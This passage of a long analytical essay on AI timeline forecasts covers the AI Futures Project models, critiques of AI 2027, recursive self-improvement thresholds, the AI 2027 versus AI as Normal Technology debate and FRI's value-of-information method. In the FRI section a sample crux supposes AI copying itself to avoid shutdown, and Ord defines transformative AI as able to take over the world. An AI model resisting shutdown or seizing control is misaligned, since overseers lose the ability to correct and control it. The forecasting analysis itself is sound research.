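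With Lifland's original parameters, taste alone was enough for runaway growth in 38% of simulations. The median time from AC to superintelligence was five years. Lifland expected the real transition to take only about two years, and Kokotajlo a year and a half.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project corrected its forecasting model, which had made very fast transitions too likely. The earlier version had left out the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it benefits from a better training method. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. His estimate went from 2.1 to 2.3 on the forecasting model's scale, while Kokotajlo's was already 3.

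Evidence about coding is mostly relevant to the second and third steps. It can show that AC is close without providing much information about m or β, which determine how soon superintelligence follows.

### A 10% change in each doubling

The date of AC depends heavily on the fourth time-horizon input, how difficult each doubling is relative to the last. As an illustration rather than anyone's forecast, suppose AI can do 3.1-hour tasks with 80% success, AC requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, and the first doubling takes four months. The horizon then has to double 9.3 times. If each doubling takes r times as long as the last, n doublings take 4 · (rⁿ − 1)/(r − 1) months, or 4n months when r is 1.

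| Each later doubling takes | First two doublings | Horizon after 12 months | Horizon after 24 months | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 7.6 months | 32 hours | 1,290 hours | 25 months |
| The same time | 8 months | 25 hours | 198 hours | 37 months |
| 10% more time | 8.4 months | 21 hours | 95 hours | 57 months |

The three paths complete their second doubling within about three and a half weeks of each other but reach AC up to 32 months apart. After a year, the highest horizon is only 55% above the lowest, a gap that a twofold measurement error could hide. After two years the difference is unmistakable, but by then the fastest path is a month away from AC, so people preparing for AC would have had little warning.

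The effect is even larger in the full model, where Kwa found that this one input could move AC from 2028 to 2049. He doubts that anyone can estimate it well, because time horizon is too loosely defined.

### titotal's criticism of the earlier model

The forecast published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 used a cruder version of the same idea. In some of its simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. Later that year, the blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecast's code and written method, arguing that the model's basic structure had little justification, that its authors had barely tested it against data, and that the write-up misdescribed parts of the code.

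One of the flaws was that today's time horizon hardly affected the accelerating forecasts. In the illustration above, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so even infinitely many doublings take only 40 months. Starting from a horizon of 3.1 seconds instead of 3.1 hours adds nearly 12 doublings, which would take almost four years at a constant four months each but add less than 11 months on the accelerating path. A forecast of this kind would have predicted AC within about three years even for AI that could do almost nothing.

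The forecasters accepted that this was probably wrong. They explained that they had chosen the 10% with current AI in mind, and would have thought such strong acceleration much less likely if AI had been starting from a lower horizon. That answers the case of the 3.1-second AI, but it also means that the acceleration came from their judgement about current AI rather than from the measurements.

*AI 2027* had a second forecasting method, which started from the date when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* agrees that RE-Bench could reasonably have been left out. It also agrees that *AI 2027* should have explained more clearly that its "exponential" case still accelerated once AI's help with research was included, and that its RE-Bench forecasts were adjusted after a curve was fitted to the scores. A programme that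 pays for corrections awarded titotal $500. The response does not agree that the model was too complicated, because the aim was to include a best guess for every factor that might matter.

The forecasts moved later over the following months. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. According to the AI Futures Project's record of its forecasts, he did so because of corrections to the model and evidence that AI was slowing some programmers down. The December model put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor had, largely because it assumed smaller research speed-ups before that point. It was a better model, but the shape of the horizon curve still depended on judgement.

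### Why Kokotajlo and Lifland gave different dates

In January 2026, when Kokotajlo and Lifland still agreed on the doubling time, Kokotajlo's median for AC was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

Most of that gap was the year and a half that Lifland added to the model's date because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. He had made the same kind of adjustment in 2025, when the *AI 2027* model predicted a slightly stronger milestone than AC for December 2028 and he said 2030. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. He also suspected that a shortage of training data would slow progress in ways the model doesn't include. Kokotajlo has been more willing to accept the model's output, and in August he moved its date for AC just one month earlier.

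By April, Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed by half a month about the doubling time, but the horizon an AC would need matters about as much. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that he cut his requirement from three years of human work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his doubling time. At Lifland's doubling time, requiring three years instead of one would put AC about seven months later.

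For the next two years, the two men expected nearly the same time horizons, rising roughly sixfold to eightfold a year and perhaps faster. METR's chart could show which of their doubling times, half a month apart, was more accurate, but it would not easily settle how far to trust a model whose most important predictions cannot be checked yet.

### Uplift and revenue

Kokotajlo and colleagues had been looking for something better to extrapolate than METR's time-horizon trend, and in a comment under their April update they said that a solid trend in coding uplift would be a significant improvement. In August they added both uplift and AI companies' revenue to the model as other ways to estimate the effective compute that AC requires.

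Under Kokotajlo's estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19 before AC arrives. That takes only 4.2 doublings, compared with 9.3 in the time-horizon illustration, so the shape of the curve affects the forecast less. At his rate of five months per doubling, AC is 21 months away. It would be 18 months away if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and 25 months away if each took 10% more. That is a range of seven months, compared with 32 in the time-horizon illustration.

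The growth rate of uplift is as uncertain as its current level. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 1.25 with one model and 4 with another seven months later, which implies that uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The second model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of the company's usual trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, who had the impression that growth had been slower.

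In the full model, current uplift and its growth rate determine how quickly coding tasks become automatable. The model then calculates the level of effective compute at which AI can do all of them. Lifland and colleagues report a median uplift of 32 at that level. They used 20 in the simpler calculation because a company might replace its programmers with AI that needs more labour than the programmers did for the same work.

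A reader objected that speeding up human programmers, by any amount, doesn't show that AI can work without them. If AI made programmers 20 times faster but failed without their supervision, a company that dismissed them would get nothing done. The full model addresses this by assuming that the automation curve eventually reaches 100%, so the reader is in effect disputing that assumption.

The authors found that the leading developer's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and they extended that relationship to the revenue they would expect at AC. Revenue is much easier to measure than uplift, but it also rises when companies find new customers or devote more chips to serving customers, neither of which brings automated coding closer.

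Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is some evidence for that date, but he had chosen the inputs to all three methods. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, except that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's result before he settled on his uplift figures. They acknowledge that they may have favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views.

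The new methods moved the forecasts by only about half a year and did not make them converge. Halstead, who had not contributed a forecast before, found the model overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60%. In November the AI Futures Project revised its dates again.

### A simpler model with a later date

Kwa wanted to know how much the forecast depended on the AI Futures Model's more speculative parts. He spent about 15 hours building a model with eight parameters and no time horizons, no separate research taste and no point at which AI does all the work. It treats AI research as one collection of tasks, of which AI can do a share f:

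dS/dt = (H/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

H is human research labour. People do only the tasks that AI can't, so automating half the tasks doubles what they get done, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. The share of tasks automated, f, follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it.

The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035 research output is between 300 and 3,000 times higher, although Kwa built the model to be conservative and ruled out superexponential growth in capability. He concludes that a very rapid transformation doesn't require the fastest assumptions of the AI Futures Model. His later date comes mainly from how much AI has to improve to automate the remaining tasks and how quickly software improvements get harder to find.

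The first of these should become visible within two years. Kwa assumes that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026, and that effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year. In this model, effective compute has to grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to raise the automated share of tasks from 50% to 73%. If that share starts at 37.5% and effective compute keeps growing at its initial rate, the share reaches 95% by January 2028 with the 4.5-fold requirement and 67% with the 67-fold one. Human researchers would be 19 times as productive in the first case and three times as productive in the second. This difference is much larger than the one between the three horizon paths after a year, but detecting it would take better measurements of uplift than anyone has now.

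### Whether the loop sustains itself

None of these forecasts shows that AI progress could keep speeding up by itself. Companies are also hiring more people and buying more chips every year, and that growth alone could be enough to reach AC. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would still get faster after the numbers of people and chips stopped growing.

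They express the answer as a product of three quantities:

return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the model uses a return of 1. It measures capability with the ECI, which rises by about 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.7 times more efficient. The least well-known quantity is how much each extra ECI point raises research productivity. For the product of the three quantities to exceed 1, each point has to raise productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

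Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% a point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, gave programmers no clear benefit, which corresponds to an uplift of 1. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 for Mythos Preview. Growth from 1 to 4 over 16 points is about 9% a point. At the threshold rate, those 16 points would have made researchers nearly 12 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even 4 is very likely an overestimate, and an uplift in coding overstates the gain in research as a whole.

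The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year, but they also cite one of tenfold. With research effort still tripling, the tenfold estimate lowers the threshold in their formula to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. But tenfold improvement is hard to reconcile with the ECI. Combined with four- or fivefold annual growth in training compute, it implies that the index should rise by around 24 points a year. Threefold improvement implies about 17, which is closer to the 14 that Epoch measures.

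Kokotajlo's uplift forecast does not meet the condition either. If uplift minus one doubles every five months while the ECI rises by 15 points a year, uplift never grows by more than 11% per point (on the formula's logarithmic scale). His simple extrapolation still reaches AC in 2028. So someone can accept that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself for now and still expect AC soon, provided that staff and computing power keep growing. The feedback would matter more if that growth slowed, and also after AC, when research taste drives progress in the AI Futures Model.

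Cunningham and colleagues give no dates, and they expect the 9% to increase. They also describe ways an acceleration could begin and then stop. AI might greatly improve one part of training but not another. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, eliminating the computing power needed for one only doubles overall efficiency. Acceleration might also be limited to tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and not reach most of the economy.

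*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold for when AI research becomes self-amplifying, by comparing the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. In this model, research can cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid without self-amplification.

The formula from Cunningham and colleagues gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose one forecaster thinks a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by 1.1%, and another thinks it raises it by 0.9%. The first expects growth to keep accelerating, while the second expects it to slow down. If people and chips stay fixed and efficiency initially triples each year, their predictions for the ECI differ by 0.8 points after one year, about 3 after two and 23 after five. The first-year difference is smaller than the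 one-point gain from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a minor release. Real companies keep adding people and chips, which would make the difference even harder to isolate.

### Compute, investment and longer timelines

AI can also speed up its own development by earning money, since better AI earns more and companies spend the earnings on chips. The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model leave out such economic effects, but Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model is built around them. In GATE, investment pays for chips and research, which raise effective compute, and effective compute determines what share of the economy's tasks AI can do. The resulting growth in output funds further investment.

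GATE is less useful for predicting benchmark scores over the next two years. Its clearest near-term result is that, under its default settings, the optimal level of AI spending is far higher than what companies were spending when Epoch released it. This gap is poor evidence about the technology, because investors in the model know how valuable automation will be, unlike real investors. Later dates in GATE depend mostly on how much effective compute the user thinks full automation requires, and on how costly it is to expand chip production quickly.

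The money loop may be strong at the moment. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, its strength is the growth in revenue per ECI point multiplied by the same 6.5. If revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points, as the AI Futures Project found for the leading developer, the strength is almost exactly 1, about the level required for self-sustaining acceleration. That is probably too high, because part of the revenue growth came from finding new customers and not from better AI. At 15 ECI points a year, a company that earns $50 billion a year would be earning $50 trillion three years later, a large part of the world's output. The loop therefore has to weaken soon after the period in which most forecasters agree, unless AI has by then made the whole economy much larger.

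Ege Erdil, a former Epoch researcher who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, expects limits like these to hold AI back for decades. In 2025 he put his median for AI that can do any remote job at around 2045. He argues that past advances in AI each needed enormous increases in computing power, and that companies can't afford to keep increasing it at the same rate far beyond 2030. He also doubts that automated researchers could make up for this with better software, because they would still need computing power for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from past software research that give him some support, including one he co-wrote. In these estimates, improvements in software have not been enough to accelerate further improvement without some additional feedback.

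Erdil's case is compatible with very fast growth in computing power, revenue and benchmark scores through 2028. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows AI down or progress stalls. By this he means something like growth in compute and staff slowing around 2030, with no breakthroughs and nothing new for companies to scale up. Erdil expects a similar slowdown in the growth of compute and staff. Kwa's model includes slower growth in both after 2029 and still gives 2032, because AI has taken over most of the research by then. The two views therefore depend on how much of AI research is automated before the slowdown, and on whether automated researchers can make progress without many more chips.

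Forecasters might still disagree even after AI research is fully automated. Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, a list of the group's forecasting work, includes a July 2026 report on what could delay runaway growth after AI has taken over research and development. A company might then have millions of virtual researchers, but some research has to happen in sequence, and adding researchers doesn't shorten it. With the exponent of 0.5 that the AI Futures Model applies to coding, a million times as many workers would work only a thousand times as fast, and with an exponent of 0.3, about 63 times as fast. Nobody has yet run a research organisation large enough to test which exponent is closer.

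## What authors of opposed scenarios agree and disagree on

In April 2025, two groups published opposite accounts of AI's future within two weeks. In *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, AI surpasses people at everything by the end of 2027. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Later that year, members of both groups looked for disagreements about the next few years and found very few.

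### The two positions

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. By early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 50% faster. The scenario attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to computing power, so overall progress is about 25% faster. By the end of 2026, OpenBrain earns $35 billion a year, the stock market has risen 30%, and junior programmers are struggling to find work. In January 2027, a new model triples the pace of algorithmic research.

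For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, they had to estimate how much AI would speed up its own development, and they thought that year's events could plausibly take five times as long or a fifth of the time.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages: researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because many of the obstacles are outside the AI. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

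They were therefore puzzled when interest in their essay surged after the release of GPT-5, which disappointed many people. They think neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is a reason to change one's mind about their position. This is consistent, but it means that the evidence arriving fastest, about what new models can do, hardly tests their view.

Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions about capabilities: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that human evolution never rewarded accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they count training and tools, including AI, as part of human ability. They think well-equipped teams of forecasters already get almost all the accuracy that the available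 data allow. Anyone testing the forecasting prediction would have to decide beforehand which tools the human team could use, since a team that could consult the AI should be able to at least match it.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't give dates for larger changes, so there is no median to compare with Kokotajlo's or Lifland's. They expect 2027 to look much like 2025, and decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think the outcome depends on what people and institutions choose to do.

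### The joint statement

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists eleven points on which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree with Narayanan and Kapoor. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. Carlini, Larsen and Kapoor had attended a two-day workshop in July 2025, where they looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

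Much of the statement concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as top humans. It would do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Only some of the points are predictions with dates:

| Kind of claim | What both sides accept |
|---|---|
| Dated prediction | AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 |
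| Dated prediction | Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and early 2029 will probably look much like 2025 |
| Dated prediction | At the end of 2029, AI might still be unreliable at simple tasks such as booking a flight |
| Undated prediction | AI will be at least as important as the internet |
| Conditional | Until strong AGI arrives, AI will be a normal technology |
| Conditional | If strong AGI arrives within a decade, it will not be a normal technology |
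| Conditional | Rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous if it happened in secret |
| Judgement about the present | Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend |
| Policy | AI should not control critical systems |
| Policy | Developers should accept independent audits, and governments should build up their own expertise |
| Policy | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good |

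The first conditional claim explains why the near-term forecasts overlap. Both sides expect that when AI automates one task, people will move to others, and that when it automates part of AI research, another part will hold the work back. Research would then speed up, but not dramatically. The *AI 2027* team adds that AI may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives, especially if AI takes a long time to go from matching people at most jobs to matching them at nearly all.

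Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI arrives within a decade. They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

The wording of the dated predictions makes the agreement look closer than it is. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will beat experts on most benchmarks by 2028 and someone who thinks there is a 90% chance can both agree that this is "possible". The workshop also looked for *strongly held* disagreements, which people who are unsure about the next few years are unlikely to have.

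The shared prediction about 2029 hides a disagreement about when strong AGI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed to it because they don't expect strong AGI any time soon. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely". Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, two to four years later than their medians when the scenario came out.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord reports that Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2028. Suppose, for illustration, that Narayanan and Kapoor would give 1%. If 2028 ended without such AI, the likelihood ratio would be 99 to 73, or about 1.4, in their favour. Someone who had started out undecided between the two forecasts would then give theirs a 58% chance of being right. If the AI did arrive by then, the ratio would be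 27 to 1 in Kokotajlo's favour, and the same person would give his forecast 96%. The AI's arrival would therefore be much stronger evidence for Kokotajlo's forecast than its absence would be for Narayanan and Kapoor's.

The agreement about 2029 may already have ended. Kokotajlo and Lifland now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. That falls short of strong AGI, but both had expected superintelligence to follow soon afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with an early 2029 that looks much like 2025.

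### What a benchmark score means

Both sides expect very high benchmark scores but draw different conclusions from them. Narayanan and Kapoor think most benchmarks are poor measures of the work they are supposed to represent. An AI could beat every human on a set of programming problems and still be unable to replace a programmer. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, which is the closest they come to giving a long-range date.

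Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that a gap exists between benchmarks and useful work, but they think it is smaller. They treat some tests, including RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. This disagreement is about current AI, and more high scores won't settle it. Comparing how often the same AI succeeds at a benchmark task and at the corresponding real job would help more.

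Everyone who signed the statement expects AI to do well on benchmark versions of everyday tasks such as booking a flight, but none of them would be very surprised if it sometimes failed badly on real websites in 2029. They disagree about how long the failures will last. The *AI 2027* team thinks developers will plausibly fix them within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the fixes to take much longer.

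Early success by a general-purpose personal assistant would be more informative than continued failure. Narayanan has said he would change his view if one worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, according to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Continued failure would do little to discredit the *AI 2027* team, who had already allowed for it.

### Three cruxes

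A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's forecast. Sarma and colleagues identify three cruxes behind the disagreement over AGI and describe the evidence that would help resolve each.

| Crux | *AI 2027* team | Narayanan and Kapoor | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: can developers reach AGI by scaling up current methods? | Current progress is leading towards strong AGI | Scaling in a lab won't be enough, because AI also needs feedback from the real world | Whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle truly new kinds of task |
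| Diffusion: how fast would AGI change the economy? | Quickly, once strong AGI exists | Slowly, because the obstacles are organisational and legal | Possibly nothing until much more capable AI meets those obstacles |
| Takeoff: how fast would AI improve after reaching human level? | Very fast, once AI has automated AI research | External bottlenecks would limit it | How much of AI research AI is doing, and whether the research itself speeds up |

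Benchmark scores alone can't settle the disagreement about capability, since both sides expect them to keep rising. Sarma and colleagues suggest looking at how AI handles unfamiliar problems, questions of cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps. If AI remained brittle on these despite far more computing power, that would support the view that current methods are insufficient. But researchers would need tests that distinguish real generalisation from sophisticated recombination of training examples, and nobody has yet worked out how to design them well.

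Sarma and colleagues use *AI 2027* as their clearest example of "scaling maximalism" and cite Narayanan and Kapoor for "economic scepticism". An economic sceptic can believe that AGI is coming soon and still expect the economy to change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a company could build strong AGI without long experience of using AI in the world.

*Lab vs. Life*, an article on the blog Second Thoughts, traces the main split to whether AI can advance inside a lab or needs use in the wider world. In *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own lab. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, each advance depends on people using the previous one, so slow adoption also slows the technology. If they are right, the question of how fast AI capabilities will improve is hard to separate from the question of how fast people will adopt them.

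A reader of the joint statement asked whether AI could learn tasks such as handling complicated travel bookings from ten real-world examples or would need 10,000. If ten were enough, slow adoption would hardly delay its learning. The reader also asked the *AI 2027* team what would happen if AI did 60% to 70% of the tasks in AI research by 2027 but people still had to supply the important ideas. In Kwa's simpler model, automating 70% of the tasks makes researchers about 3.3 times as productive, and the remaining 30%, which people still do, limits the pace.

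AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. Sarma and colleagues present the argument for rapid diffusion, which is that such AI could adapt to each organisation and solve many of its own deployment problems. Today's AI can't do that, so its slow adoption doesn't refute the argument. For the same reason, Sarma and colleagues think this crux may be impossible to resolve gradually.

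The disagreement about takeoff is more likely to yield early evidence, because automation of AI research should be visible before superintelligence is. But a rising share of research done by AI would not prove that progress was accelerating, because companies might need more automation just to maintain their current pace as improvements get harder to find. Most of the relevant data also belongs to the companies.

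Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider the question of AI self-improvement central. They think AI that improved its own design would still face the same external limits, and that researchers are nowhere near building such AI. But they admit that achieving self-improvement would make their view more likely to be wrong.

### Adoption and economic output

The two sides disagree even about the current speed of adoption, which they can observe. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using ChatGPT's first two months as evidence of fast adoption, because many early users were trying out something they had heard a lot about. By their account, ChatGPT took roughly another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million, so average growth fell from about 50 million users a month to about 8 million.

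They also distinguish between having access to a capability and using it seriously. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but that figure included those who used it to transcribe dictated notes. The proportion who used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

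In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a 2025 World Bank conference, Narayanan reported that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Assuming AI made people 25% more productive in those hours, overall productivity would rise by 0.1% to 0.9%. Economists could easily miss an effect of that size in GDP statistics.

These figures come from an early stage of adoption, and AI has improved considerably since then. The studies Sarma and colleagues cite are from the same period. Danish researchers found minimal economic effects up to early 2024. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them.

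Narayanan and Kapoor would expect slow adoption and flat GDP, but neither would count against the *AI 2027* team's forecast, because the team signed a statement saying that AI would spread gradually until strong AGI. Even in their scenario, bureaucracy slows the American military's adoption of AI in late 2026. GDP in 2028 could look much the same whether strong AGI arrives in 2030 or 2080. Some economists would expect productivity to stay flat at first even with a transformative technology, because companies need years to reorganise around it.

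Faster growth would also be hard to interpret. A moderate increase could come from ordinary adoption of better products, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and a huge increase before strong AGI arrived would surprise both sides.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, built a model in which improvements in computing could lead to a singularity, an enormous acceleration in economic growth. He then checked economic data for early signs that real economies were moving in that direction.

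The answer depends mainly on how easily information technology can substitute for other inputs. A standard economic formula shows why:

Y = (a · K^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital (including computers), L is labour, and a sets the relative importance of capital. As with coding tasks in the AI Futures Model, a negative ρ means a shortage of one input limits output. If ρ is positive, capital can replace labour, and output can keep growing with capital alone. Capital's share of income then approaches 100% as capital per worker increases.

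*Are we approaching the singularity?*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises six of the tests:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity grows faster | Productivity growth was slowing |
| Wages grow faster | Wage growth was slowing |
| Almost all income goes to capital | Capital's share was rising by about half a percentage point a year, and would need roughly a century |
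| Capital becomes very cheap | Apart from computers, its cost was falling fairly slowly |
| The capital stock grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking relative to output |
| Information technology dominates the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would need more than a century |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The first two results are the most direct evidence, since a singularity would consist of faster growth. The results for capital's share and information technology do fit an approaching singularity, but a very distant one.

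Nordhaus circulated the paper in 2015 and published it in 2021, so his data predates ChatGPT. One commenter on the forum post accepted the results as evidence against an early singularity and, based on economic evidence alone, would have put the chance of one by 2100 at probably under 50%. The commenter still considered an early singularity a serious possibility, and noted that Nordhaus used a fairly short run of data and a model with strong assumptions.

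The estimates of a century or more also assume that current rates continue. In the formula above, if capital per worker grows at a rate g, capital's share s rises each year by ρ · g · s · (1 − s). If that share is 40% and rising by half a percentage point a year, it would take about 160 years to reach 95% at a constant g, but only 16 if g were ten times as high. *AI 2027* predicts a sudden change of roughly this kind, starting inside one company, and past national statistics can't rule that out.

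The tests could be more useful for monitoring the economy from now on. If capital's share of income began rising by several percentage points a year, that would be strong evidence against gradual change. But the rise might not appear in the statistics until well after AI had automated AI research.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks it is a mistake to choose between short and long timelines, because well-informed people from different fields still disagree and nobody is well placed to judge all of their evidence. Anyone with a narrow forecast would have to be nearly sure that equally capable people were wrong. Many experts are very unsure themselves. Even Kokotajlo, regarded as a leading advocate of short timelines, gave an 80% interval for AI that matches top experts that ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

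Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. He thinks some disputes come from people describing different parts of similar distributions. For example, one person says AI could transform the world within a few years, another says it will more likely take ten or twenty, and both can be right.

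But wide distributions can still differ in ways that matter. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that his milestone would arrive during the current American presidential term and a 35% chance that it would arrive during the next, or 63% by January 2033. Ord gave about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years. The two milestones differ somewhat, but a government relying on Kokotajlo's forecast would have much more reason to hurry.

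Combining forecasts also seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's warning against looking for a middle ground. They argue that their view and that of *AI 2027* rest on incompatible explanations of how technology affects society, so borrowing parts of each could produce a contradictory one. Ord's approach can avoid the contradiction, because a forecaster can give each complete explanation a probability and combine the dates they imply without assuming that both are partly true. But Narayanan and Kapoor give no distribution of dates, so anyone using this approach would have to invent one for them.

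Ord also defends milestones with vague boundaries. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers at the bottom can sensibly plan for walking through the cloud, even though they won't know exactly when they enter it. On the way up, they will notice a thin mist and start arguing about whether they are in the cloud yet. He thinks this is already happening with AGI, and mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that current AI qualifies as AGI.

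Vaguely defined milestones become less useful as they get closer, as Ord acknowledges. An ambiguity of two or three years hardly affects a forecast for 2060, but it can be larger than the gap between forecasts for 2028 and 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people will necessarily recognize AGI even after someone has built it. Ord's own threshold, a doubling in the speed of scientific progress, is also hard to identify because economists and scientists have no agreed way to measure it.

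## How conditional disagreement is measured

Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team could name the kinds of evidence that bear on their disagreement, but not say how far a given result would change any of their views. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) measures this by asking forecasters how probable a near-term event is, and what they would forecast on a longer-term question if the event happened. It uses the answers to calculate how much each forecaster should expect to learn, and whether two forecasters should expect to disagree less.

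### Three answers and an implied fourth

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues applied the method in 2023 to 22 people, half of them sceptical about the danger from AI and half concerned. They call the distant question U, for "ultimate question". In their study, U was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. U could also be whether AGI will arrive by some date. The near-term question, C, is a possible crux, and nearly all the cruxes in the study were due to resolve by 2030.

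Each participant gave three probabilities: P(U), P(C), and P(U given C), the probability of U if C happens. A forecaster's P(U) has to be the average of what they would think if C happened and what they would think if it didn't, weighted by how probable each is. The three answers therefore imply a fourth:

P(U given not-C) = (P(U) − P(C) · P(U given C)) / (1 − P(C))

Most of the work is finding a good C. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks, the researchers turned about 11 of the most promising into precise questions, and participants spent up to ten minutes on each. They spent about an hour on four of the questions. In another project, on "conditional trees", the Forecasting Research Institute took its questions from interviews with experts, who named events that would change their estimate of extinction risk. To count as plausible, an event had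 to have at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened.

### Value of information

Value of information (VOI) is how much a forecaster expects the answer to C to change their own view of U. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts U at 20% and sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. They would raise U to 28% if it did and, by the formula above, lower U to 15.7% if it didn't.

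To measure the size of such changes, the researchers use the log score, which rates a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Suppose a forecaster moves from an old probability q to a better-informed one, p. If p is right, their expected log score improves by an amount known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

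VOI is the average of this improvement over the two possible answers to C:

VOI = P(C) · KL(P(U given C)‖P(U)) + (1 − P(C)) · KL(P(U given not-C)‖P(U))

With base-10 logarithms, the value is 0.00797 for a move from 20% to 28% and 0.00267 for a move from 20% to 15.7%. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives 0.0045, the figure Rosenberg and colleagues report. Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information of C and U.

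A value of 0.0045 is hard to interpret, so FRI compares it with the best possible question, which is U itself. If an infallible oracle told the forecaster whether U would happen, the expected gain would be:

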